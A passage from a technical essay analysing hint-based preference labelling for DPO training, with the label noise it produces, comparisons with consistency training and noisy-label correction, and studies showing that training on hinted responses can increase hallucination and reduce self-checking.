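| **A second unassisted response** | The effect of everything except hints |

In the last run, both responses come from the same distribution, so the implied reward is zero and DPO has no preference to learn. Any consistent gain would have to come from the rest of the procedure. G-Zero's length filters could produce such a gain because they create a preference even among randomly labelled pairs.

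The run with other questions' hints isn't enough to show that the real hints help, because irrelevant advice can make responses worse and the real hints would then look useful only by comparison. *Beyond Correct Answers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this in questions about images. A model had to judge claims such as "the cup is left of the bowl". One kind of hint restated which object was which, and the other swapped the two objects. The prompt told the model to answer the question even if the hint was inaccurate.

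If N is accuracy without a hint, G with the faithful hint and B with the swapped one, then

$$G - B = (G - N) + (N - B)$$

The accuracy gap between good and bad hints is the help from the good hint plus the harm from the bad one. A Qwen3 vision model scored 81.5% without a hint. The faithful hint lowered this by 0.7 points and the swapped hint by 5.7, so the 5-point gap between them came entirely from the harm done by the swapped hint. On a second set of images, the drops were 1.4 and 10.6 points. Other models behaved differently. For GPT-4.1-mini, the faithful hint raised accuracy on the first set by 2.4 points and the swapped hint raised it by 1.5.

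Ordinary hint-based labels depend only on how much the hint improves the chosen response, since the rejected response is unassisted. If the Qwen3 averages described a single question, the ideal model trained on these labels at β = 1 would be right 80.8% of the time, slightly less than before training. With the faithful hint for the chosen response and the swapped hint for the rejected one, the formula for two contrasting hints gives 85.5%. A faithful hint that doesn't improve responses can therefore still make a useful pair with a harmful hint, if the harmful hint produces the same mistakes the model makes by itself.

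### How often models follow a wrong hint

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, asked three small models multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with a hint for each option in turn. They sorted the hinted responses by how the answer changed:

- **Motivated:** the model switches to the option in the hint.
- **Resistant:** the model keeps its original answer, although the hint points elsewhere.
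- **Aligned:** the model had already chosen the option in the hint.

Algebra word problems had the largest share of resistant responses, while questions about everyday knowledge had a much larger share of motivated ones. Models switched most often when the prompt made it look as if they had already given the hinted answer, less often when the hint was an expert's supposed opinion, and least often when it was an XML tag.

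Models follow hints more readily on loosely constrained questions than in algebra, where a model can check a suggestion and a person or program can check the answer. This is a problem for hint-based labelling because the loosely constrained questions are closer to those that developers want to label without checking the answers. A eulogy, for example, allows even less checking than a question about everyday knowledge.

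Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, measured how often models chose a wrong answer that a hint suggested. Each type of hint had 110 trials:

| Hint | Wrong option chosen |
|---|---|
| **A user who is usually right believes it** | 45.5% |
| **A textbook gives it** | 40.9% |
| **A tag marks it as verified** | 15.5% |
| **A domain expert marked it** | 14.5% |
| **A label says "high confidence"** | 11.8% |
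| **87% of people selected it** | 9.1% |
| **A system message confirms it** | 8.2% |

These rates somewhat overstate the influence of the hints, because a model might have picked the same wrong option anyway. In Mehta's main experiment, which ran 5,788 trials on 11 models, 22.1% of responses chose the hinted option and 18.6% chose one of the two other wrong options, an average of 9.3% each. If the three wrong options would have been equally tempting without the hint, it accounts for about 13 of the 22 points. Mehta didn't record exactly how the questions were sampled, so small differences between hint types mean little.

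Asking a model to watch out for hints may not help. When Mehta told the models to look for hints and say whether they would follow them, the share that chose the hinted wrong answer rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. The questions may have differed in difficulty between conditions, but the increase is large.

### What the rates mean for label noise

Suppose that each hint names an answer and that a share w of the hints are wrong. The model follows a hint with probability f, and otherwise gives the same answer as it did unassisted. Its unassisted accuracy is p. A pair can then differ in correctness only if the model follows the hint. A wrong hint reverses the pair when the unassisted response was right, and a right hint orders the pair correctly when the unassisted response was wrong. As a share of the pairs that differ, the reversed ones make up

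$$\frac{w f p}{w f p + (1-w) f (1-p)} = \frac{w p}{w p + (1-w)(1-p)}$$

The probability of following cancels. How readily the model follows hints decides how many pairs differ, but the share with the wrong label depends only on the accuracy of the hints and of the model:

| | Model right 40% unassisted | Model right 60% unassisted | Model right 90% unassisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **95% of hints right** | 3% | 7% | 32% |
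| **80% of hints right** | 14% | 27% | 69% |
| **60% of hints right** | 31% | 50% | 86% |

The labels are right more often than wrong exactly when the hints are more accurate than the unassisted model. A model that writes its own answer hints, with no information beyond what it has when it answers, would produce labels no better than chance. G-Zero may do better because its hints are supposed to give advice, not answers, and naming a suitable method can be easier than carrying it out. But the calculation shows why the advice has to contain something the Generator wouldn't have thought of unaided.

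Mehta's rates give a rough idea of how many pairs would differ in correctness. If 80% of hints are right and the model is right 60% of the time without them, a following rate of 45.5% would put 14.6% of all pairs in the correct order, reverse 5.5%, and leave 80% tied. At a rate of 8.2%, 2.6% would be correctly ordered, 1.0% reversed, and over 96% tied. A model that ignores most hints is rarely misled by wrong ones, but it produces hardly any pairs that could teach it to be correct.

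All this assumes that the model follows right and wrong hints equally often. If it followed right hints twice as often, the mislabelled share in the example would fall from 27% to 16%. Mehta tested only wrong hints, so those results can't show whether models follow the two kinds at different rates. Mirtaheri and Belkin say that models may process correct hints differently from misleading ones, but leave the question open. Random sampling also adds reversals, as in the earlier calculation for pairs with accuracies of 60% and 40%.

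Hint-based labelling already includes an unassisted response, so one can find the motivated responses by comparing the two final answers. When there are no final answers to compare, a probe might help. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained classifiers on models' internal activations to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether it would switch to the hinted answer. The classifiers achieved an AUC between 65% and 82% (guessing gets 50%), but only on multiple-choice questions. Neither comparing answers nor probing shows whether the hint was right.

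### The opposite rule

Consistency training also uses responses to a prompt with and without extra text, but it treats the response without the extra text as the one to imitate. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) applies this method to biasing text, such as a user's mistaken opinion. The model first answers the plain question, and is then trained to give that same response when the prompt contains the biasing text.

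Suppose the model derives 400 for the counting question, but argues for 500 when the user adds "I think the answer is 500". Consistency training would train the model to answer 400 despite the remark. If the same sentence were given as a hint, hint-based labelling would make the argument for 500 the chosen response. Both methods label a response as better based on the prompt that produced it, without checking whether its answer is correct.

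Consistency training moves the model's behaviour with the extra text towards its behaviour without it, while hint-based labelling does the reverse. The training prompt includes the extra text in consistency training but not in hint-based labelling.

Training against one bias, without correct answers as labels, reduced biased reasoning for eight other biases that the training data didn't include. The method needs a version of the prompt without the bias, which isn't always possible. For instance, a multiple-choice question must list its options in some order, so rewriting it can't remove a model's preference for the first option.

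*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) extends the idea to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It compares training on the written response with training the model's internal activations to match. Training on responses gave the stronger defence against jailbreaks, but training on activations had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests. With both methods, the model generates its own training data, so the data don't go out of date as an older model's would.

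Which rule applies depends on whether the extra text is a better guide to the right response than the model's own judgement. A checked solution usually is, but a flattering remark or a jailbreak isn't. When the text names an answer, the previous calculation shows that the assisted response is the better choice if the text is right more often than the unassisted model. The pair alone doesn't give either training method this information, because a good hint and a misleading remark can change the response by the same amount. Someone has to know where the text came from and how reliable that source is.

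G-Zero lacks that information. It rewards the Proposer for any text that changes the Generator's probabilities, whereas consistency training tries to remove this kind of sensitivity.

### Can training correct the wrong labels?

Even if many hint-based labels are wrong, a training method could correct for them. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) does this without a judge or verifier. It treats each label as possibly correct, reversed or meaningless, and estimates which from the margin in the DPO loss, β[s(x, y_w) − s(x, y_l)]. The margin is positive if training has so far shifted the model towards the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and negative if it has done the opposite.

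The method first rescales the margin by its recent average and spread across the data, which gives a score z. It then weights the three possibilities:

$$q_{\text{clean}} \propto e^{z/\tau}, \qquad q_{\text{flip}} \propto e^{-z/\tau}, \qquad q_{\text{tie}} \propto e^{-|z|/\tau'}$$

Here τ and τ′ set how sharply the weights change, and I have left out fixed starting weights. When both are 1, a pair with z = −2 gets a weight of 96% for a reversed label. The loss uses these weights to combine ordinary DPO, DPO with the labels swapped, and a term that discourages any preference. Training starts with ordinary DPO because the margins are uninformative until the model has learned something.

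Cho and colleagues tested this by swapping the two responses in a random share of pairs. With 30% of the pairs swapped, a 1.5B model trained with the method still beat one trained by plain DPO on the unaltered data in 61.9% of comparisons. When they instead replaced 30% of the pairs with ties, the method won 68.5% of comparisons against DPO on the same data. That looks promising for hint-based data, in which ties may be the most common kind of pair.

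The corrections are far from perfect for individual pairs. With 20% of labels swapped, the method gave a swapped pair a higher weight for a reversed label than an untouched pair about 73% of the time. This weight also predicted where an independent reward model would disagree with the original labels, so the method seems to detect some natural errors as well as artificial ones.

Errors caused by hints are harder to detect than random ones because the same error can appear in many pairs. A randomly swapped pair is easier to detect because the other pairs train the model in the opposite direction and make its margin negative. But suppose the Proposer often gives the advice "Subtract the multiples of each number, and add nothing back." In most pairs on counting problems, the preferred response then makes the same mistake, and the model learns it. These mislabelled pairs get positive margins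 and count as clean. The few pairs in which the preferred response uses the correct method get negative margins, and PLC-DPO may reverse those instead.

Ties cause a similar problem. If hints regularly make responses more structured, the model soon learns to prefer structure and gives a clearly positive margin to a pair in which both answers are wrong. The method would then treat the pair's label as sound, although the label carries no information about correctness.

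Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin may be misleading when the trained model and the reference model share systematic errors. They also expect the method to fall back to plain DPO when the data set is extremely small, which could well apply to the 730 pairs in G-Zero's first round. The relevant test would give the model wrong hints for a known share of the questions, some random and some repeating the same bad advice. It would then compare how many of the resulting errors the method finds for each type of hint.

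## What does not carry over once the hint is gone

Training on an assisted response can do harm even when it is better than the unassisted one. The model has to learn to write it from the question alone, and it has to suit a user who never saw the hint. Four things can go wrong:

| Problem | Question and hint | Assisted response (chosen) | Unassisted response (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copied solution** | The counting question, with "599 of the numbers are divisible by 2 or 5" | "Since 599 numbers are divisible by 2 or 5, the answer is 400." | "Removing the 499 even numbers leaves 500, so the answer is 500." |
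| **Unsupported fact** | "Where is Benedict located?", with "Hubbard County" | "Benedict is in Hubbard County." | "Several places have that name. Which state do you mean?" |
| **Reference to the hint** | The counting question, with the method | "As suggested, I'll add back the 99 numbers I subtracted twice. The answer is 400." | "Subtracting 499 and 199 from 999 leaves 301." |
| **Length or style** | "Is 400 divisible by 5?", with "Be thorough" | "Answer: yes. Reason: 400 ends in 0. Conclusion: 400 is divisible by 5." | "Yes, because it ends in 0." |

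The copied solution is correct but doesn't show where 599 comes from, so it trains the model to state a total without working it out. Nothing in the question about Benedict points to Hubbard County. The phrase "As suggested" would confuse a user who made no suggestion. The last pair teaches the model to pad a one-line answer.

### The imitation gap

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in agents that learn by copying a better-informed teacher. The imitation gap in the title is the difference between the teacher's behaviour and what the student learns.

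In the simplest version of one of their examples, an agent chooses between three doors. Two of them hide a reward of 2 and a loss of 2, in a random order each time. The third always gives a reward of 1, but the agent has to learn a code to open it. The teacher can see which door has the reward of 2 and always opens it. The student can't see this, so by copying the teacher it learns to open one of the two risky doors at random, which earns 0 on average. The third door would earn 1 every time, but the teacher never opens it. If another door with a loss of 2 is added, the student's average drops to −0.67.

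Weihs and colleagues prove a general rule. If the student can represent any behaviour that depends only on what it sees, the best imitation is

$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s)\;\big|\; s \text{ looks like } o\big]$$

where a is an action, s the full situation and o the part of it that the student sees. The student averages the teacher's behaviour over all situations that look the same to it.

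The same thing happens with hint-based preference pairs. Suppose the hint names the winning door, and the unassisted student opens the cautious door 60% of the time and each risky door 20% of the time, which earns 0.6 on average. The assisted choice then earns more in 80% of pairs, and the two choices are the same in the other 20%, so no label is wrong when judged by what each choice earned. But averaged over the hints, A gives each risky door a probability of 0.5 and the cautious door a probability of 0. The cautious door's implied reward is therefore −∞, so at any β the ideal model never opens it, and average earnings fall from 0.6 to 0.

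In that example, the cautious response is to ask which Benedict the user means. A model that sees the county in the hint has no reason to ask, so the labels train it to name a county even when it doesn't know which one is correct.

Weihs and colleagues address this by having the student imitate the teacher only where it could predict the teacher's choice from its own observations, and learn from rewards everywhere else. Hint-based labelling has no such rewards for the cases where the student couldn't predict the choice.

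### Facts that come from the hint

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) in effect tested hint-based labels directly on factual writing. They had Llama-2-7B write biographies with and without passages from a search system, then trained it with DPO on pairs in which the response written with the passages was chosen and the plain one rejected. This is the labelling rule with a passage as the hint.

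They trained on 500 subjects and tested on 183 others. FActScore splits each biography into single claims and gives the percentage that are correct:

| | FActScore | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Untrained, without passages** | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| **Untrained, with passages** | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| **Imitating its own plain responses** | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| **Imitating the assisted responses** | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
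| **DPO, assisted preferred to plain** | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |
| **DPO, own responses ranked by FActScore** | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |

The passages clearly helped while they were in the prompt. But after training on the resulting pairs, the model was much less accurate without the passages than it had been before, and it made over 50% more false claims. Training the model only to imitate the assisted responses did far less damage, so the preference training seems to have made the problem worse.

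Lin and colleagues' explanation is that the assisted responses contain information the model doesn't know, so training encourages it to state things it is unsure of. This fits the imitation gap. A model can learn from other people's biographies that a biography should include a birthplace, but not where a new person was born. The number of claims supports this explanation. After DPO, the model made about 48 claims per biography, compared with 36 before training and 35 in the assisted responses, so it was doing more than matching the amount of detail in the chosen text.

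This is only one experiment on a small model several years old, and almost all of its hints were facts. A hint about what to include or leave out wouldn't carry the same risk.

In the same month, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled test of the earlier suspicion that new facts cause false statements, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They trained PaLM 2-S to answer short factual questions and varied the share of unknown facts in the training data. Before this training, they asked the model each question many times, with ten different sets of examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, as with the question about Benedict.

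The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and learning them was what lowered its accuracy. When training stopped after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and they made almost no difference. After 50 passes the harm was large. A model trained only on unknown facts, tested on questions the original model had always answered correctly, scored 95.6% with early stopping and 55.8% after 50 passes. Across all runs, accuracy fell by about 0.8 points for each additional tenth of the training set made up of unknown facts the model had learned.

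These were imitation experiments, and Gekhman and colleagues left DPO to future work. Later studies have focused on why the damage spreads to other facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more likely even in unrelated contexts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes most of the harm to interference between similar items. After learning that a fictional city called Bergadena is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same kind of fact about places with names like "Loc_fcfb42" had no such effect, even when there were many new facts. Natural-language hints about realistic people and places would be more like Bergadena than "Loc_fcfb42".

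### Lost self-checking

A model that has the worked solution to a mathematics problem doesn't need to search for it or check its own work, so its response won't show how to do either. This is true even though the solution adds no facts about the outside world, since the answer follows from the question.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured this on 100 problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B usually failed. They counted ten words that often signal doubt or checking, including "wait", "maybe" and "check". The solutions came in two parts, a long stretch of reasoning and a short final write-up:

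| In the prompt | Correct | Length (tokens) | Doubt words |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing extra** | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| **Final write-up only** | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| **A response written earlier with the full solution** | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| **Full solution** | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The responses written with the full solution were shorter, but they also had only a third as many doubt words per token as the unassisted ones. To find out whether this matters, Kim and colleagues trained the model to imitate 800 correct responses of one kind or the other, then tested it without solutions:

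| Accuracy (%) | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| **Trained on unassisted responses** | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| **Trained on solution-guided responses** | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

Every training response was correct in both cases, so a verifier would have accepted them all. But training on the assisted responses cut the model's accuracy on the AIME problems by more than half.

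The comparison can't separate the effect of losing doubt from the effect of much shorter responses. Kim and colleagues therefore ran ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty on the ten words, even in correct attempts. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than it did under self-distillation. This is reasonable evidence that discouraging these words does harm, but "check" and "might" have other uses, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from making ordinary sentences harder to write.

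Hint-based pairs could cause a larger loss than imitation. If the draws on the 100 problems are independent, both responses are right in about 29% of pairs, and the short, confident one always gets the preferred label. In most of the remaining pairs, the unassisted response is wrong, but DPO would make its checking less likely along with its mistake.

Self-checking matters less when the test questions resemble the training questions. Earlier work reported that self-distillation made responses in chemistry shorter and more accurate, but Kim and colleagues point out that training and testing used the same six types of question. In their own experiments with up to 128 mathematics questions, self-distillation quickly raised the training score while shortening responses to as little as an eighth of their length. With 512 questions, its training score fell behind GRPO's.

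The effect can also build up. When Kim and colleagues slowly updated the teacher toward the student instead of keeping it fixed, responses shortened faster and accuracy fell further, because the student's increased confidence carried over to the teacher. G-Zero has a similar loop, since each round's Generator writes the assisted responses that train the next. This may have contributed to the very short responses in its third round.

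### Which models and which kinds of help

A model that seldom checks its work has less to lose. In their review, Robert and Qader report that Kaur and colleagues found privileged information harmful to models trained to reason at length, with relative losses of up to 17%, but helpful to models trained to follow instructions. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* shows the same split between closely related models. These are changes in mathematics accuracy, in points, after training with a full solution in the teacher's prompt:

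| | Training on up to 256 tokens | Training on up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B-Thinking** | −5.1 | −9.6 |
| **Qwen3-4B-Instruct** | +1.1 | +1.5 |
| **OLMo-3-7B-Think** | −2.7 | −4.7 |
| **OLMo-3-7B-Instruct** | +3.4 | +1.3 |

The kind of help the teacher gets also matters. Robert and Qader cite a comparison in which a larger model taught a smaller one, and the student was tested on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. The student's accuracy was 63.0% when the teacher had no extra information, 59.5% when the teacher had the final answer, and 71.3% when the teacher had hints that laid out the steps without working them out.

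One explanation for these results uses a criterion from robotics: privileged information, which is available only during training, is safe if the student can reconstruct it from the inputs it will have afterward. In one driving system, a first agent learned with access to the exact position of everything on the road, and a second learned to imitate it from camera images. This worked because the images also showed roughly where everything was. By the same criterion, a hint to use inclusion and exclusion is fairly safe, because the counting question suggests the method. A hint about the grandmother's sailing trips isn't, because nothing in the request for a eulogy mentions them.

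The criterion is harder to apply to mathematics, where the question always determines the answer, so whether a student can reconstruct the answer depends on its ability and how much room it has to reason. Robert and Qader say that their ranking of kinds of help has only partial support, and that no study has compared all the kinds under self-distillation with the same models and tests.

### Length and style

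Losing self-checking tends to shorten responses, but harmful training can also lengthen them. In the same diagnostic study, three Qwen3 models that reasoned at length both before and after training became less accurate, and their responses grew by 18% on average. The most extreme case was a version of Qwen3-4B that had learned mathematics by imitating worked solutions. Self-distillation cut its accuracy from 34.7% to 2.0%, lengthened its responses from 14,300 to 32,900 tokens, and reduced the share with a properly formatted answer from 89% to 3%.

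The teacher's style alone can greatly reduce accuracy. When the three models reasoned at length but the teacher was set to answer directly, training lowered average accuracy from 53.5% to 36.6%. With a teacher that also reasoned at length, accuracy fell only to 50.7%. Both teachers were given the full solution, so the 14-point difference came from how each would have written its response.

In preference pairs, a difference in style is a risk when it is consistent. If a solution in the prompt makes nearly all the assisted responses shorter than their partners, the model learns to be brief, even on problems that need a long search. Length has little net effect on training when half the assisted responses are longer than their partners and half are shorter.

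### When both responses become less likely

Even a sound assisted response may not become more likely, because DPO often lowers the probabilities of both responses in a pair. A simplified model shows how this happens and why it is more likely when the two responses are similar.

Suppose training can change only how much the model likes headings. It multiplies the probability of each response by exp(w·f), where f is the number of headings and w starts at zero, and then rescales. The rejected response has two headings, the chosen one has three, and a third response, which is in no pair, has six. DPO raises w because the chosen response has more headings than the rejected one. When w reaches 0.5, the probabilities have changed as follows:

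| | Headings | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rejected response** | 2 | 30% | 8% |
| **Chosen response** | 3 | 30% | 13% |
| **Response outside the pair** | 6 | 40% | 79% |

The loss has improved because the rejected response's probability fell further than the chosen one's, but the response that gained probability is one nobody labelled. Something similar probably happened in Geng and colleagues' experiment, where training a model to prefer responses with three headed sections over those with two led it to write 81.

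With many features instead of one, let φ(y) be the list of a response's features and φ̄ the average list over everything the model might write. Let d = φ(y_w) − φ(y_l) be the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. A small DPO step changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to

$$d\cdot\big(\varphi(y_w)-\bar\varphi\big) \;=\; |d|^2 \;+\; d\cdot\big(\varphi(y_l)-\bar\varphi\big)$$

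The first term on the right is never negative, but the second can be if the rejected response lies on the far side of the average. In the example the terms are 1 and −1.9, so the chosen response loses probability. Halving the difference between the responses halves the second term but quarters the first, so a negative second term outweighs the first more easily when the responses are similar.

When one model writes both responses in a pair, they are likely to be alike, since they share its vocabulary, layout and habits. If G-Zero's filter works as Huang and colleagues intend and keeps pairs whose responses are hard to tell apart, it makes this problem more likely.

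At the start of training, the chosen response's probability has some protection against falling. The rejected response is then an ordinary sample from the model, and averaged over many such samples, the first step raises the chosen response's probability (or leaves it unchanged if that response is exactly average). This protection fades as training moves the model away from the one that wrote the rejected responses. Drawing new samples during training, as in PBSD, should preserve more of it.

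### Safeguards and their evidence

Most of the evidence for safeguards comes from imitation or distribution matching, so it may not apply fully to hint-based pairs:

| Problem | Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Copied solutions, lost self-checking** | Hints about the method only | Tested in distillation, with mixed results |
| **Unsupported facts** | Checking the assisted response without the hint | Related checks tested in imitation and DPO |
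| **References to the hint** | Removing or penalizing telltale words | Penalty tested in π-Distill, with little effect on scores |
| **Changes in length** | Limits on the ratio between the two lengths | Upper limit used in G-Zero, but not in its comparison of filters |
| **Both responses less likely** | An added imitation loss on the chosen response | No test on hint-based pairs |
| **Any of these** | Measuring the benefit after removing the hint | Approximated in HiLL |

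Giving less of the solution reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In Kim and colleagues' measurements, giving only the final write-up preserved most of the doubt words. It also did less damage in self-distillation than giving the full solution, but the student still did worse than the untrained model on competition problems. Another method that Robert and Qader describe, AR-OPD, starts from the predictions of a teacher that sees only the first half of the solution, then moves them 60% of the way towards those of a fully informed teacher. This reduced shortcuts by more than 20%. A hint restricted to method can still bring in outside facts, as the advice to mention sailing does.

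To find unsupported facts, a judge could read the question and the assisted response without seeing the hint, then identify which statements the question supports. This would catch the sailing trips and phrases such as "as suggested", but it requires the judge that hint-based labelling was meant to avoid. Lin and colleagues instead checked claims against retrieved text, and chose both responses in each pair from the model's unaided writing. In a larger system built on Llama-2-70B, this approach raised FActScore by 5.6 points over standard training without weakening instruction following.

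Gekhman and colleagues' test for unknown facts needs no judge. Removing the unknown examples from their training data avoided most of the harm of long training and did not hurt performance with early stopping. For hint-based pairs, one could sample several unassisted responses and drop a pair if its chosen response states a fact that none of them contains. The filter shouldn't be too strict, because in their experiments, training on facts the model sometimes got right gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right. If applied to reasoning, the same filter could remove the methods the hints were meant to teach.

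A length filter has to limit how much shorter the assisted response can be, as well as how much longer. G-Zero's filter limits only how much longer it can be, so it would have accepted the solution-guided responses in Kim and colleagues' measurements, which were on average one-seventh as long as the unassisted ones.

An imitation loss would stop the chosen response from becoming less likely, but it would also make any unsupported facts in that response more likely. It is therefore safer to check the response's content before adding the loss.

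The most informative measurement is the trained model's performance without the hint. The search passages and the worked solutions both looked excellent while they were in the prompt, but the models were much worse than before after training on the results. HiLL's reliance penalty estimates this risk for each hint before training, but only from the model's current probabilities. The control run proposed earlier, with pairs of unassisted responses, would measure the benefit directly. Its test questions should differ in type from the training questions, because shorter and more confident reasoning can look like progress on familiar types.
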